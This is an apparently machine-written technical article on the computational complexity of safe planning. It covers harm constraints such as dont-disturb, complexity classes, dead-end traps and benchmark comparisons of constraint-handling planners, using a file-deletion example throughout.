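# The computational cost of harm avoidance and tidiness in AI planning

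## Planning problems, harm constraints and computational cost

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called a planner, can work out in advance a sequence of actions that leads from the present state of the world to a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966, when researchers were trying to give a wheeled robot called Shakey some autonomy. Shakey used a 1971 planner called STRIPS to move between locations and push objects around, and planning researchers still use a simplified form of the STRIPS language.

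A goal describes only a small part of the world. The planner is free to change the rest in any way that helps reach the goal, and some of those changes do damage. Weld and Etzioni (1994) gave two examples in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. A construction robot ordered to fill a pothole repairs the road but leaves the steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, or "softbot", ordered to bring disk utilisation below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files without first copying them to tape.

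The paper's title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni drew four questions from it:

1. How should one formalise the notion of harm?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an intractable amount of computation?
3. What should an agent do when it cannot reach its goal without causing harm?
4. When should an agent step in to stop people from hurting themselves?

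They proposed two constraints as a partial answer: dont-disturb, which takes priority over the goal, and restore, which requires the agent to clean up after itself unless doing so conflicts with the goal. They left open whether a planner could handle trade-offs "short of using expensive decision theoretic techniques".

Agents still delete files that their users wanted to keep. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, described a handful of cases involving the model GPT-5.6 in the coding tool Codex. Most often the model had tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and had then deleted the directory by mistake. These cases only partly resemble the softbot's, because the model had not predicted what its command would do, whereas the softbot predicted correctly but its orders did not tell it to keep the files. Weld and Etzioni's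 framework covers only the softbot's case, because it assumes that the agent can predict exactly what each action will do.

### A planning problem, written out

That assumption belongs to classical planning, the simplest and most studied form of the subject. The agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, nothing except the agent changes the world, and each action has a single predictable outcome. A classical planning problem then has four parts:

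- a finite set of fluents, which are facts that can be true or false;
- an initial state, which fixes the fluents that are true at the start;
- a set of actions, each with preconditions (what must hold before the action can run) and effects (the fluents it makes true or false);
- a goal, which is a set of fluents that must be true at the end.

A state *s* is the set of fluents true at some moment. An action *a* can run in *s* when *s* contains all its preconditions. It produces the new state *s′* = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*), where add(*a*) contains the fluents that *a* makes true and del(*a*) those it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions that can run in order and end in a state where the goal holds.

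The softbot's task shrinks to a problem with one file, `paper.tex`, and three fluents. `on-disk` means that the file is on the disk, `on-tape` that a copy is on tape, and `space` that disk utilisation is below 90%. At the start only `on-disk` is true. The goal is `space`. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| `archive` | `on-disk` | `on-tape` | nothing |
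| `delete` | `on-disk` | `space` | `on-disk` |
| `retrieve` | `on-tape` | `on-disk` | `space` |

The plan `delete` reaches the goal in one step, and the plan `archive`, `delete` reaches it in two. After the longer plan, `retrieve` can still restore the file, though this gives up the disk space. After the shorter one, no action can run and the file is permanently lost. Both plans are correct by the definition above, so a planner that searches for the shortest plan will return the one that destroys the file.

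Three fluents allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of true and false. The agent can reach only four of them in this example, because the disk has space exactly when the file is off it. In general, *n* fluents give 2ⁿ states, because each further fluent doubles the number of combinations. A disk with 20 files needs 41 fluents, two for each file (`on-disk` and `on-tape`) and one for free space, which give about 2.2 trillion states. The written description of the problem grows only about twentyfold. The number of actions can also become very large. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million versions of a single "load" action in a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

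### Complexity classes

Complexity theory measures how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. The standard distinction is between polynomial growth, such as *n*², and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. For an input of size 100, a computer running a billion steps a second would finish *n*² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

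The theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes. Five of them matter for planning and harm:

- **P** contains the questions that some method answers in polynomial time, for instance whether two numbers have a common factor.
- **NP** contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is one: the assignment itself is the proof.
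- **co-NP** is the mirror image, where every "no" has a short proof. Whether a formula is true under *every* assignment belongs here, since one failing assignment settles the matter.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that some method answers with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- **EXPTIME** contains those that some method answers in exponential time. Whether White can force a win from a given position on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard is an example.

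P lies inside both NP and co-NP, which both lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. Nobody has proved that P is smaller than NP, or even than PSPACE, though nearly everyone in the field expects that it is. A question is *complete* for a class when it belongs to the class and every other question in it can be translated into that one in polynomial time, so a fast method for one complete question would give a fast method for every question in the class.

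### Finding a plan is PSPACE-complete

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a planning problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete.

One half of the proof shows that a program can decide whether a plan exists using modest memory. If a plan exists, then one with fewer than 2ⁿ steps exists, because any longer plan visits some state twice and the planner can cut out the loop. A program can check whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from state *A* to state *B* by trying every state *M* as a halfway point. It checks whether at most *N*/2 steps lead from *A* to *M*, then reuses the same memory to check whether at most *N*/2 steps lead from *M* to *B*. It splits each of these checks in the same way. After *n* halvings, 2ⁿ steps become one, so the program holds at most about *n* halfway points at once, though it may run for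 an extremely long time.

The other half shows that planning is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander took an arbitrary computer with limited memory (a Turing machine) and described it as a planning problem. Fluents record the symbol in each memory cell and the machine's position and state, three actions reproduce each step, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. A planner that could quickly decide whether any given planning problem has a solution could therefore quickly decide every question in PSPACE.

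No action in this construction has more than two preconditions or more than two effects, and the three disk actions stay within the same limits. The difficulty therefore depends on actions that can make fluents false, rather than on elaborate actions. If actions only make fluents true, no fluent has to change more than once, so the shortest plan has at most *n* steps. Deciding whether a plan exists then takes only polynomial time, provided that preconditions only require fluents to be true, as they do here. If a precondition may also require a fluent to be false, the problem is NP-complete, because making one fluent true can block an action that the plan needs later. Bylander's other restrictions that give polynomial time are also severe, such as banning preconditions altogether.

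### Checking, finding and optimising

"Safe planning" can mean any of four computational tasks, and a claim that it is cheap or expensive may hold for one of them and fail for another. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, keep them apart:

| Task | In the disk example | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one action | Can `delete` run now, and what does it change? | Polynomial |
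| Checking a finished plan | Does `archive`, `delete` work, and does the file survive somewhere throughout? | Polynomial in the size of the problem and the plan together |
| Finding an acceptable plan | Is there any plan that frees space and keeps a copy? | PSPACE-complete |
| Finding the best plan | Is there such a plan with a cost of at most *K*? | PSPACE-complete |

Checking a plan means simulating it one action at a time. This takes little time relative to the plan's length, but the shortest plan for a problem can be exponentially long, and then even reading it takes exponential time. Weld and Etzioni's claim to detect potential harm "in polynomial time" applies to the check on a single action, and they found it hard to estimate how their constraints affect the search for a whole plan.

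Finding an acceptable plan and finding the best one are in the same complexity class, and neither can be done in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE (Helmert and Röger 2025, *Computational Complexity of Planning*). Optimising can still be harder for particular families of problems. Helmert (2006), in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, studied the test problems from two international planning competitions. In five families, including truck deliveries and the scheduling of satellite observations, a planner can find some plan in polynomial time by handling one part of the goal after another, but finding a shortest plan is NP-complete. Weld and Etzioni relied on this kind of difference when they chose a satisficing planner, which stops at any plan that meets its constraints and achieves its goal.

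### Utility functions and Markov decision processes

A utility function defines "best" by assigning a number to each outcome, so that any two outcomes can be compared. Weld and Etzioni describe it as a "partial order over world states", which is loose because a partial order may leave two states unranked. Suppose that free disk space adds 10, losing the only copy of the file subtracts 100, and each action subtracts 1. Then `archive`, `delete` scores 8, doing nothing scores 0 and `delete` alone scores −91. With these numbers the planner needs no separate rule against destroying files, but if the user valued disk space at 200, the softbot would delete the only copy whenever the tape drive was broken.

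When outcomes are uncertain, the usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for what happens. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains all the history relevant to predicting the next one. The solution is normally a policy, which specifies an action for every state instead of a single fixed sequence. Decision-theoretic planning is the search for a plan or policy with high expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

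If `archive` fails one time in ten, an agent that runs `archive` and then `delete` without checking that the copy exists has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−92) = −2, which is worse than doing nothing. A policy that repeats `archive` until the copy exists, and only then deletes, has an expected utility of about 7.9.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) treats classical planning as the special case of this model in which every action has one certain outcome and only the goal matters. The general case also has 2ⁿ states for n fluents, so methods that list every state soon become impractical as n grows.

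### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A worst-case result describes the hardest input of each size, so most inputs may still be easy. The disk problem with three fluents is trivial, and a disk with thousands of files is hardly more difficult if the planner can archive and delete each file separately.

Bylander found his results "not encouraging" for planners meant to work in any domain, yet such planners do work on many problems. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports his explanation that successful systems exploit the structure of the particular domain. Bäckström and Jonsson add that much of the theoretical difficulty comes from problems whose shortest plans are exponentially long, and that many applications never produce such problems. If plans must be of polynomial length and each step is easy to check, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. That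 is still hard in the worst case, but most of the competition problems are no harder than this.

One exception is the Airport family, which includes data from Munich Airport and requires a planner to direct aircraft along taxiways under safety rules. Two aircraft on the ground may not share a segment, and certain pairs of segments may not be in use at the same time. Helmert proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete by translating into this setting a puzzle in which tokens slide along a network and may never stand on neighbouring points. The proof relies on the separation rules. However, *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) describes an extraordinarily large gap between worst-case and typical behaviour in this family. The gap presumably exists because real taxiways seldom resemble the puzzle.

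Using the average case instead of the worst case requires an assumption about which problems will turn up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* observe that without fairly specific assumptions of this kind, the worst case is often the more reliable guide. The designer of a general-purpose softbot has little basis for such an assumption, since users choose both the goals and the rules.

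Bylander's theorem implies that, unless P equals PSPACE, no planner can answer quickly for every combination of actions, rules and goals. In the classical setting, the only consequence of a planner running out of time is that the user's goal isn't met, because only the agent changes the world. If it gives up before acting, the disk stays full and the files stay where they were.

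## Rules the planner must never break

A goal describes only how a plan should end, so it is a poor place for a wish such as "never leave a file without a copy". Weld and Etzioni gave the planner a separate list of such wishes, which they called dont-disturb constraints. Their rule for backups is:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

Here ∨ means "or", and *f* stands for any object. The protected condition for `paper.tex`, written in the fluents of the disk problem, is `on-tape` ∨ `on-disk`. An agent is *safe* if it guarantees to keep every such rule, even if that means refusing an order.

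### The definition

Let *W*₀ be the initial state and *W*ⱼ the state after the *j*-th action of a plan with *n* actions. Let *C* be the protected condition and *Cθ* an instance of it, which means *C* with particular objects in place of its variables. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) when, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every instance *Cθ*:

if *Cθ* is true in *W*₀, then *Cθ* is true in *W*ⱼ.

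If the planner leaves the order of some actions open, every possible order must pass. The plan `delete` fails at its first step, because `paper.tex` was on disk at the start and is then neither on disk nor on tape. The plan `archive` then `delete` passes, because a copy exists on disk or tape after each step.

The "if" distinguishes this rule from one that requires *C* to be true always. Suppose all files of a user called Gore should be closed to other readers, but his `.plan` file is already open to everyone when the agent receives its order. No plan can satisfy an always-true rule, because the initial state already breaks it. Dont-disturb requires the agent only to keep the other files closed. It amounts to a list of always-true rules, one for each instance of *C* that holds at the start.

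Later planning languages adopted parts of this idea. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), to which Weld contributed, set out a standard notation for planning problems. It reused the tape and `.plan` examples under the name "safety constraints" and kept the exemption for violations that already exist. However, it lets a plan break a constraint part-way if the constraint holds again at the end, so an agent could open a private file to everyone and close it afterwards. The online reference planning.wiki rates support for the feature package that includes these constraints as poor or non-existent. Version 3.0 of the language has constraints that Green, in *Requirements (PDDL 3.0)*, describes as goals that must hold in every state. That wording covers every step, as dont-disturb does, but has no exemption for existing violations.

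### Why the rules cannot contradict each other

Any set of dont-disturb constraints is mutually consistent, because an agent that never acts satisfies all of them by leaving everything as it was at the start. A user can therefore add such constraints without checking them against the existing ones.

Always-true rules have no such guarantee. "The door is always open" and "the door is always shut" conflict, and rules that use "every" and "some" can conflict in subtler ways. Checking for conflicts is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. Weld and Etzioni derived this from a result about first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Any sentence of that logic can be turned into a rule that the sentence must always be true, and some world can satisfy the rule exactly when the sentence is free of contradiction. A program that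 could check all such rules could therefore tell whether any given sentence of first-order logic is contradictory, which Church and Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The result matters most to someone who writes rules before knowing where the agent will work. Once the list of objects is fixed and finite, a program can check whether the rules are consistent by trying every combination of facts, though this may take exponential time. Even consistent rules may still exclude every plan that reaches the goal.

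### Testing a new effect

A planner that builds its plan forwards from the initial state can compute the state after each action and check whether a rule still holds. Weld and Etzioni worked with partial-order planners, which start from the goal, add actions that achieve it, and leave the order of those actions open for as long as possible. When such a planner adds an action, the full state in which the action will run usually isn't settled yet, so the planner has to work out the conditions under which the action would break a rule.

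A function called `violation` supplies that condition. It takes one effect *E* and one constraint *C* and returns one of three answers:

- *false*, if *E* can't break *C*;
- *true*, if *E* breaks *C* whatever else holds;
- a formula that describes when *E* breaks *C*.

An effect that makes *P* false breaks the constraint *P* ∨ *Q* when *Q* is false. For `delete`, the effect that takes the file off the disk breaks the backup rule when `on-tape` is false. The other effect, `space`, doesn't appear in the rule, so the condition for it to break the rule is *false*.

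Each test compares every literal in the action's effects with every literal in the constraint. A literal is a fluent or its negation, and the constraint is written in conjunctive normal form, a series of "or" clauses joined by "and". With *e* literals in the effects and *c* in the constraint, the test takes O(*ec*) time, so the work grows at most in proportion to *e* times *c*. For `delete` and the backup rule, *e* and *c* are both 2, which gives four comparisons. An action with 10 effects and a rulebook of 500 literals would need 5,000.

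Rewriting can make a rule much longer, however. Consider the rule that at least one of ten servers must be both running and backed up, which has 20 literals as written. In conjunctive normal form, it has a clause for every way of choosing either "running" or "backed up" for each server, which makes 1,024 clauses of ten literals each. With 20 servers, there are about a million clauses and 21 million literals. The test is polynomial in the size of the rewritten rule, which can be exponentially larger than the rule the user wrote.

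Unbound variables can make a planner lose *completeness*, the guarantee of finding an acceptable plan whenever one exists. A partial-order planner may add a step that deletes a file *x* before choosing which file *x* is. If *x* could be a protected file, `violation` may report a threat that disappears once the planner chooses an unprotected file. The planner may then miss an acceptable plan, though any plan it does find is still safe. Weld and Etzioni believed that restoring completeness would make the test take exponential time in the worst case. Effects that apply to every object, such as deleting all files in a folder, don't cause this problem.

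### Four repairs

When `violation` returns anything other than *false*, the planner has four possible responses:

1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner accepts the action as harmless.
2. **Confront.** If the action has the effect only under some condition *S*, the planner accepts the action and adds a subgoal that *S* must be false when the action runs.
3. **Evade.** If the effect breaks the rule only under some condition *R*, the planner accepts the action and makes sure that *R* will be false afterwards.
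4. **Refuse.** The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

Suppose the softbot must free disk space and considers the Unix command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the file. The test returns "when `paper.tex` is not on tape". Disavowing fails because the file exists at the start, so its absence would be new. Confronting also fails because `rm` removes the file unconditionally. The planner can refuse the command, but then it has to free the space some other way.

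The planner can also evade, by ensuring that the file is on tape after `rm` has run. It finds out what this requires through *goal regression*, which works backwards through an action from what must be true after it to what must be true before it. Since `rm` has no effect on the tape, the file must already be on tape when the command runs. That becomes a new subgoal, which `archive` achieves, so the plan is `archive`, `delete`. If the tape drive is broken and nothing else would free the space, the softbot refuses the order.

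An example in the manual by Ghallab and colleagues shows when confronting works. A briefcase at home contains a paycheck, and its owner wants the briefcase at the office and the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase moves an object only if the object is inside. With a dont-disturb constraint on the paycheck's location, the planner can confront the threat by taking the paycheck out before moving the briefcase.

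Each repair takes little computation when the planner chooses it. Disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, confronting takes time proportional to the size of *S*, refusing takes constant time, and evading takes as long as the regression. The new subgoals may still lengthen the search for a complete plan.

As the paper words it, disavowing is too lenient for rules that contain "or". Suppose the user wants free disk space and a blank tape, and the agent also has an action `erase-tape`. The planner archives the file, deletes it from the disk and then considers erasing the tape. The effect of `erase-tape`, that the file is not on tape, was already true in the initial state, so the planner may disavow the threat and accept the action. The file is then gone from both places, although the definition forbids that. The planner should check whether the protected condition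 was false at the start, rather than whether the effect was true. Weld and Etzioni use this check in their clean-up procedure for restore constraints.

### Hard cases for the definition

A file that the agent creates during the plan has no protection. It was neither a file nor on tape in the initial state *W*₀, so its instance of the backup rule was false there, and the agent may delete it at any later step. This lets the agent remove temporary files without backing them up first, but it also lets the agent delete a file that holds the only results of a week's computation. The new file becomes protected when the user gives the next order, because the rule refers to the state in which the agent receives an order. The longer the agent works on a single order, the more valuable its unprotected files can become.

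Existing damage is treated the same way. If the agent happens to close Gore's `.plan` file in one step, it may open the file again in the next. The rule also doesn't prevent further harm of the same kind when a condition is already false. If the only relevant fluent is `clear(highway)` and a chunk of tar already lies on the road, the pothole robot can add an oil slick without breaking the rule. A separate fluent for each stretch of road would prevent some of this harm but make the planning problem larger.

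The backup rule also protects only what its fluents describe. Overwriting `paper.tex` with an empty file leaves a file of that name on the disk, so the rule permits it. Renaming the file to `final.tex` loses nothing, but it counts as a threat because `paper.tex` no longer exists.

Weld and Etzioni used the example dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", to show that no constraint can be inconsistent. They described it as a legal rule that prevents the agent from changing the truth value of any instance of *P*. Under the definition as printed, it prevents nothing, because no instance of "*P* and not *P*" is true at the start, so the definition's "if" condition is never met.

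The rule has the effect they described only if the planner treats its two halves separately. Then whichever of *P*(*a*) and ¬*P*(*a*) is true at the start must remain true. The `violation` test apparently handles rules this way, since it works on the clauses of their conjunctive normal form.

The choice of reading also affects ordinary rules. Suppose a rule protects "*f* is on disk and *f* is private", but the file *f* is on disk and public. If the planner reads the condition as a whole, the condition was false from the start, so the agent may delete the file. If the planner reads the parts separately, the file must stay on disk. Reading the parts separately seems closer to what a user would want, but it makes the protection depend on wording. "*P* and not *P*" and "*Q* and not *Q*" are logically equivalent, yet the first would prevent changes to *P* and the second would prevent changes to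 *Q*. Writing a separate constraint for each part avoids the ambiguity.

### Listing every effect

The definition compares states the planner predicts, so it relies on a static and fully known world. If someone else wipes the tape between `archive` and `delete`, an agent following a safe plan still destroys the file. Later work on uncertain outcomes relaxes this assumption.

Each action's description must also list every fact that the action changes, even when the agent knows everything and nobody interferes. Weld and Etzioni called this requirement "unpalatable" but standard. For example, the description of lifting block A off block B must state both that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear, although the second fact follows from the first.

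Leaving out such a fact disables the rule without warning. Suppose a user protects the condition that a thesis compiles into a finished document, which requires all its chapters to be on disk. If the description of `rm chapter3.tex` mentions only the missing chapter, `violation` finds nothing in common between the effect and the rule, returns *false*, and lets the planner delete the chapter.

Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, defines the *ramification problem* as the problem of handling such indirect effects, which follow from general laws about how parts of the world depend on each other. A designer who states these laws once doesn't have to repeat their consequences in every action, but this raises two difficulties. First, planners normally assume that a fact persists unless an action changes it, and they must drop that assumption where a law applies. Second, the laws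 alone may allow absurd changes. For example, if a lamp is lit exactly when two switches are closed, and someone closes the second switch, the law holds whether the lamp lights up or the first switch springs open. The planner therefore needs information about what causes what.

Planning languages use a simpler arrangement in which actions change only basic facts, and rules called axioms determine the derived facts from them in each state. Ghallab and colleagues warned that without axioms the designer faces a complex software engineering problem, because every action must then describe its effect on every fact it might change.

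*In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel, 2005) discusses a test problem about an electricity network with power sources, lines and switches. A line has power when a path of closed switches connects it to a source. Suppose a rule forbids the planner from cutting power to a hospital's line. Opening a switch cuts off the hospital only if no other path remains. A network of 20 successive loops, each with two branches, has 2²⁰ paths, or about a million, and a designer who listed them would need a condition for each. An axiom needs only two cases: a line has power if it connects directly to a source, or if it connects through a closed switch to a line that has power. Such an axiom is *recursive*, because it defines a fact partly in terms of itself.

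### The cost of deriving indirect effects

Axioms shorten the description but can make the safety test much harder. Thiébaux and colleagues proved that with recursive axioms, deciding whether a single action can reach the goal is EXPTIME-complete. The hard part is working out the derived facts, so checking whether one action breaks a rule about a derived fact can be just as hard. Since P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, no polynomial-time test can cover all such cases.

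The proof uses derived facts that relate many objects. If a fact has *n* places and three objects can fill each one, it has 3ⁿ instances, or about 3.5 billion when *n* is 20. Having power is a property of one line, so a network of 1,000 lines has only 1,000 such facts, and a program can find them by tracing connections outwards from the sources. More generally, deriving facts takes polynomial time when the description lists the facts and axioms individually, without variables. A planner that knows the state after each action can then derive indirect effects and check its rules quickly.

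The `violation` test runs before the state is known, so it doesn't have that advantage. For the hospital line, it would have to return the condition that no other path of closed switches remains, which can again be exponentially long when written out path by path.

Translating the axioms into ordinary actions beforehand helps only in some cases. Thiébaux and colleagues showed that if the axioms aren't recursive, a program can translate them in polynomial time without lengthening the plans. The rule about the thesis and its chapters isn't recursive, so it can be translated this way. If the axioms are recursive, every translation makes either the problem description or the shortest plans grow faster than any polynomial in the worst case, unless EXPTIME equals PSPACE. In the team's experiments with the FF planner, even a simple built-in treatment of axioms clearly outperformed translation.

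A careless translation can also let the planner break a safety rule. One published method turns each axiom into an extra action that records the derived fact, but Thiébaux and colleagues point out that the planner doesn't have to use these actions. They give a problem in which an action makes *a* true, *b* follows from *a*, and the goal is to have *a* without *b*. The original problem has no solution, but the planner can solve the translated version by making *a* true and never running the action that records *b*. If *b* stands for "the thesis no longer compiles", the planner can delete a chapter and still satisfy the translated rule, because it never records that the thesis no longer compiles.

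## Why finding a safe plan can be hard when checking one is easy

Suppose the softbot's disk holds a large file, `film`, and a small one, `notes`. Only deleting `film` would free enough space. The agent can't erase the tape, which has room for only one file. Without the backup rule, a single `delete` would reach the goal, but the rule requires the agent to archive `film` before deleting it. Archiving `notes` first breaks no rule, so it passes the `violation` test, but it fills the tape, and then no safe plan can reach the goal.

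A rule that is cheap to test on one action can therefore still block every route to the goal that was easy to find.

### Avoid conditions

An avoid condition is a formula φ that must be false in every state of the plan, including the first and the last. For the backup rule, φ is "some file is on neither disk nor tape". Any set of dont-disturb constraints can be written as one avoid condition, which is true whenever any protected instance is false.

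Deciding whether some plan reaches the goal and avoids φ is PSPACE-complete, just as it is without φ. The problem can't be easier than ordinary planning, because the two are the same when φ is never true. It isn't harder either, because the halving method that decides ordinary planning with modest memory still works if the program skips every state in which φ is true. Nebel (2011), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, proved more generally that planning stays PSPACE-complete when preconditions may be any combination of "and", "or" and "not".

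This concerns planning problems as a whole. For a particular family of easy problems, a rule can make a large difference.

### A trivial problem that a rule makes hard

Suppose a problem has *n* variables, all unset at the start. The agent can set each variable only once, using one action to set it to true or another to set it to false. The goal is to set them all. Without constraints, finding a plan is trivial because any choice of values gives a plan with *n* steps.

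Now take a logical formula made of clauses, and forbid every state that falsifies a clause. A state falsifies a clause when the agent has set all the variables in it to the wrong values. With the clauses (*a* or *b*), (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or *c*), the avoid condition φ is:

(*a* false and *b* false) or (*a* true and *c* false) or (*b* true and *c* false)

A safe plan ends with values that satisfy every clause, and an agent that knows such values can set the variables in any order without entering a forbidden state. A safe plan therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether it is satisfiable is NP-complete if clauses may contain three literals. The example here has two literals per clause and can be solved in polynomial time, so it only illustrates how the construction works. Problems in this family are no harder than NP-complete because every plan has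 exactly *n* steps and is easy to check.

Suppose the agent first sets *c* to false. No clause is false yet, because *a* and *b* are unset, so the action passes the test. But the second clause now requires *a* to be false, the third requires *b* to be false, and the first requires one of them to be true, so no safe completion exists.

Each variable can be unset, true or false, which gives 27 states. Eight are forbidden, and the agent can still finish safely from 16 others. In the remaining three, *c* is false, and *a* and *b* are either both unset or one is unset and the other false. These states are allowed, but they form a *trap*, a set of states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal without breaking a constraint.

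Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time test can always recognise traps. With such a test, an agent could set the variables one by one, each time choosing a value that does not lead into a trap, and would find a safe plan after at most 2*n* tests.

A planner that enters a trap while still searching can back out and try something else, though this takes time, but an agent that acts while it plans may be unable to get out. Stopping is then safe only if nothing else changes the world, so a shield has to steer the agent away from some states well before a violation.

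### Computing traps in advance

Recognizing every dead end takes too much computation, so planners look for traps that have short descriptions. *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends* (Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner, 2016) defines a trap as a conditional invariant, a formula that, once true, stays true in all later states. If the formula also rules out the goal, every state that satisfies it is a dead end.

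Their algorithm runs before the search. It lists every combination of *k* facts, where *k* is a small number that the user chooses. It then repeatedly discards any combination that is compatible with the goal or from which some action leads outside the combinations still on the list. When it can discard no more, the remaining combinations describe a trap. Its running time is polynomial for a fixed *k* but exponential in *k*. With 1,000 facts, there are about 500,000 combinations of two, 166 million of three and 41 billion of four.

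Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, extended this idea to rules. A set of states is a trap in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- every goal state in the set satisfies φ;
- every action that leads out of the set starts or ends in a state that satisfies φ.

In the example, the nine states with *c* false form such a set, because the agent can't change *c* back and every complete assignment with *c* false falsifies a clause. Confirming this requires showing that φ holds in all those assignments, and checks of that kind are co-NP-complete in general. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore used a simpler check, which tests whether the known facts already include a single forbidden combination. It never reports a false trap, but it can miss real ones. In the example, it can't confirm the trap from "*c* is false" alone. The algorithm misses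 the trap with *k* = 2 but finds it with *k* = 3, by describing each of the three permitted states with three facts.

### Learning traps during the search

A planner can also learn from its own failures. The method of Steinmetz and colleagues searches forward from the initial state and never enters a state that satisfies φ. When it finds a group of states from which every exit leads to a forbidden state or a known trap, that group is also a trap.

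The planner then shortens the description. It starts with one fact in each state that conflicts with the goal and adds more facts only where needed to keep the trap closed. Suppose the search has set *c* and *a* to false and found that neither value of *b* works. The lesson "*c* is false, *a* is false, *b* is unset" doesn't mention any other variable, so if the problem has 50 more, it can save the planner from repeating the failure in any of their 3⁵⁰ combinations.

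Their other method is abstraction, which merges many states into blocks and looks for a path between blocks. If every path from a block to the goal passes through a block whose states all satisfy φ, the planner can discard every state in the starting block.

If the blocks are too coarse, the planner can miss the danger. In an example from Steinmetz and colleagues, *x*, *y* and *z* start at 0 and the goal is *z* = 1. One action sets *y* to 1, another sets *x* to 1 if *y* is 1, and a third sets *z* to 1 if *x* is 1. The rule forbids *y* = 1, so no safe plan exists. An abstraction that ignores *x* misses this because the third action seems available immediately. The planner tries that apparent plan, finds that the action can't run, and splits the first block by the value of *x*. Every remaining path then goes through *y* = 1. To adapt the process to rules, the team also let the planner split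 a block whenever an apparent plan enters a forbidden state.

### Testing the methods

Steinmetz and colleagues compared these methods with plain pruning, which only skips forbidden states, and with three ways of compiling the rule into the planning problem:

- adding the negation of φ to every precondition and to the goal;
- adding a small automaton that checks the rule between actions;
- defining an axiom that derives "forbidden" from φ, and requiring "forbidden" to be false before each action and at the goal.

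They used two kinds of test problem. In six existing domains, they separated out rules that the original designers had included in the action descriptions. One example in their technical appendix is that an elevator must never carry members of two conflicting groups together. In four transport domains, they generated rules automatically. They found a plan that met the current rules, then added a rule against using two or three of its road segments, chosen at random, in the same plan. They repeated this until no plan met all the rules, then dropped the last rule to get a solvable version.

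Each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

| Method | Finding any plan (573 problems) | Finding a cheapest plan (573) | Proving that no plan exists (290) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the preconditions | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Rule as an automaton | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Rule as an axiom | 152 | not supported | 65 |
| Plain pruning | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Pruning with learned traps, starting from *k* = 2 | 279 | 198 | 139 |
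| Pruning with tailored abstraction, up to 25,000 blocks | 262 | 184 | 86 |

When a safe plan exists, trap learning adds little to plain pruning. Three of the domains contain no traps apart from the forbidden states, so the extra work is wasted there. Abstraction solved slightly fewer problems than pruning because building the blocks takes time. Computing traps with *k* of 4 or more often took too much computation to help.

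The gain is much larger when no safe plan exists. In one domain the goal is to hire every diver for a cave expedition, but hiring some divers rules out hiring others. The team made 20 problems unsolvable by arranging these exclusions in a cycle. Plain pruning proved 7 of them unsolvable, and the learned traps proved all 20. Across all the unsolvable problems where the team could compare the two methods, the traps reduced the number of visited states by a geometric mean factor of about 216.

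An agent may refuse an order because it knows that no safe plan exists, or because it gave up without knowing whether one does. Trap learning makes the first, justified kind of refusal more common. The size of the gain probably depends on the test set, since the team built the transport problems and the unsolvable problems so that the rules would matter.

### When compilation stays small

Compilation is attractive because it lets an existing planner handle rules without changing its search. Planners also use it for soft goals. Compilation did poorly in this experiment mostly because the compiled problem was so large.

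For 20 files, the backup rule's negated avoid condition is that each file is on disk or tape. Many planners accept only a plain list of facts as a precondition, so the compiler has to make a separate version of each action for every way of choosing "disk" or "tape" for each file. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of each action. With an `archive`, a `delete` and a `retrieve` action for each file, 60 actions become about 63 million.

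Nebel found a translation that avoids this explosion. It adds bookkeeping actions that evaluate the formula piece by piece before each real action. The description then grows only polynomially, but the plan gets longer by a factor of up to one plus the number of parts in the formula. For the 20 files, this factor is about 80. Nebel doubted that a translation that lengthens plans this much would be practical, since planners at the time usually failed well before 100 steps.

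He also proved that no translation of reasonable size can keep every plan within a constant factor of its original length, however long the compiler runs. A fixed number of simple actions can do no more than a logic circuit of fixed depth, and some formulas need deeper circuits as they grow.

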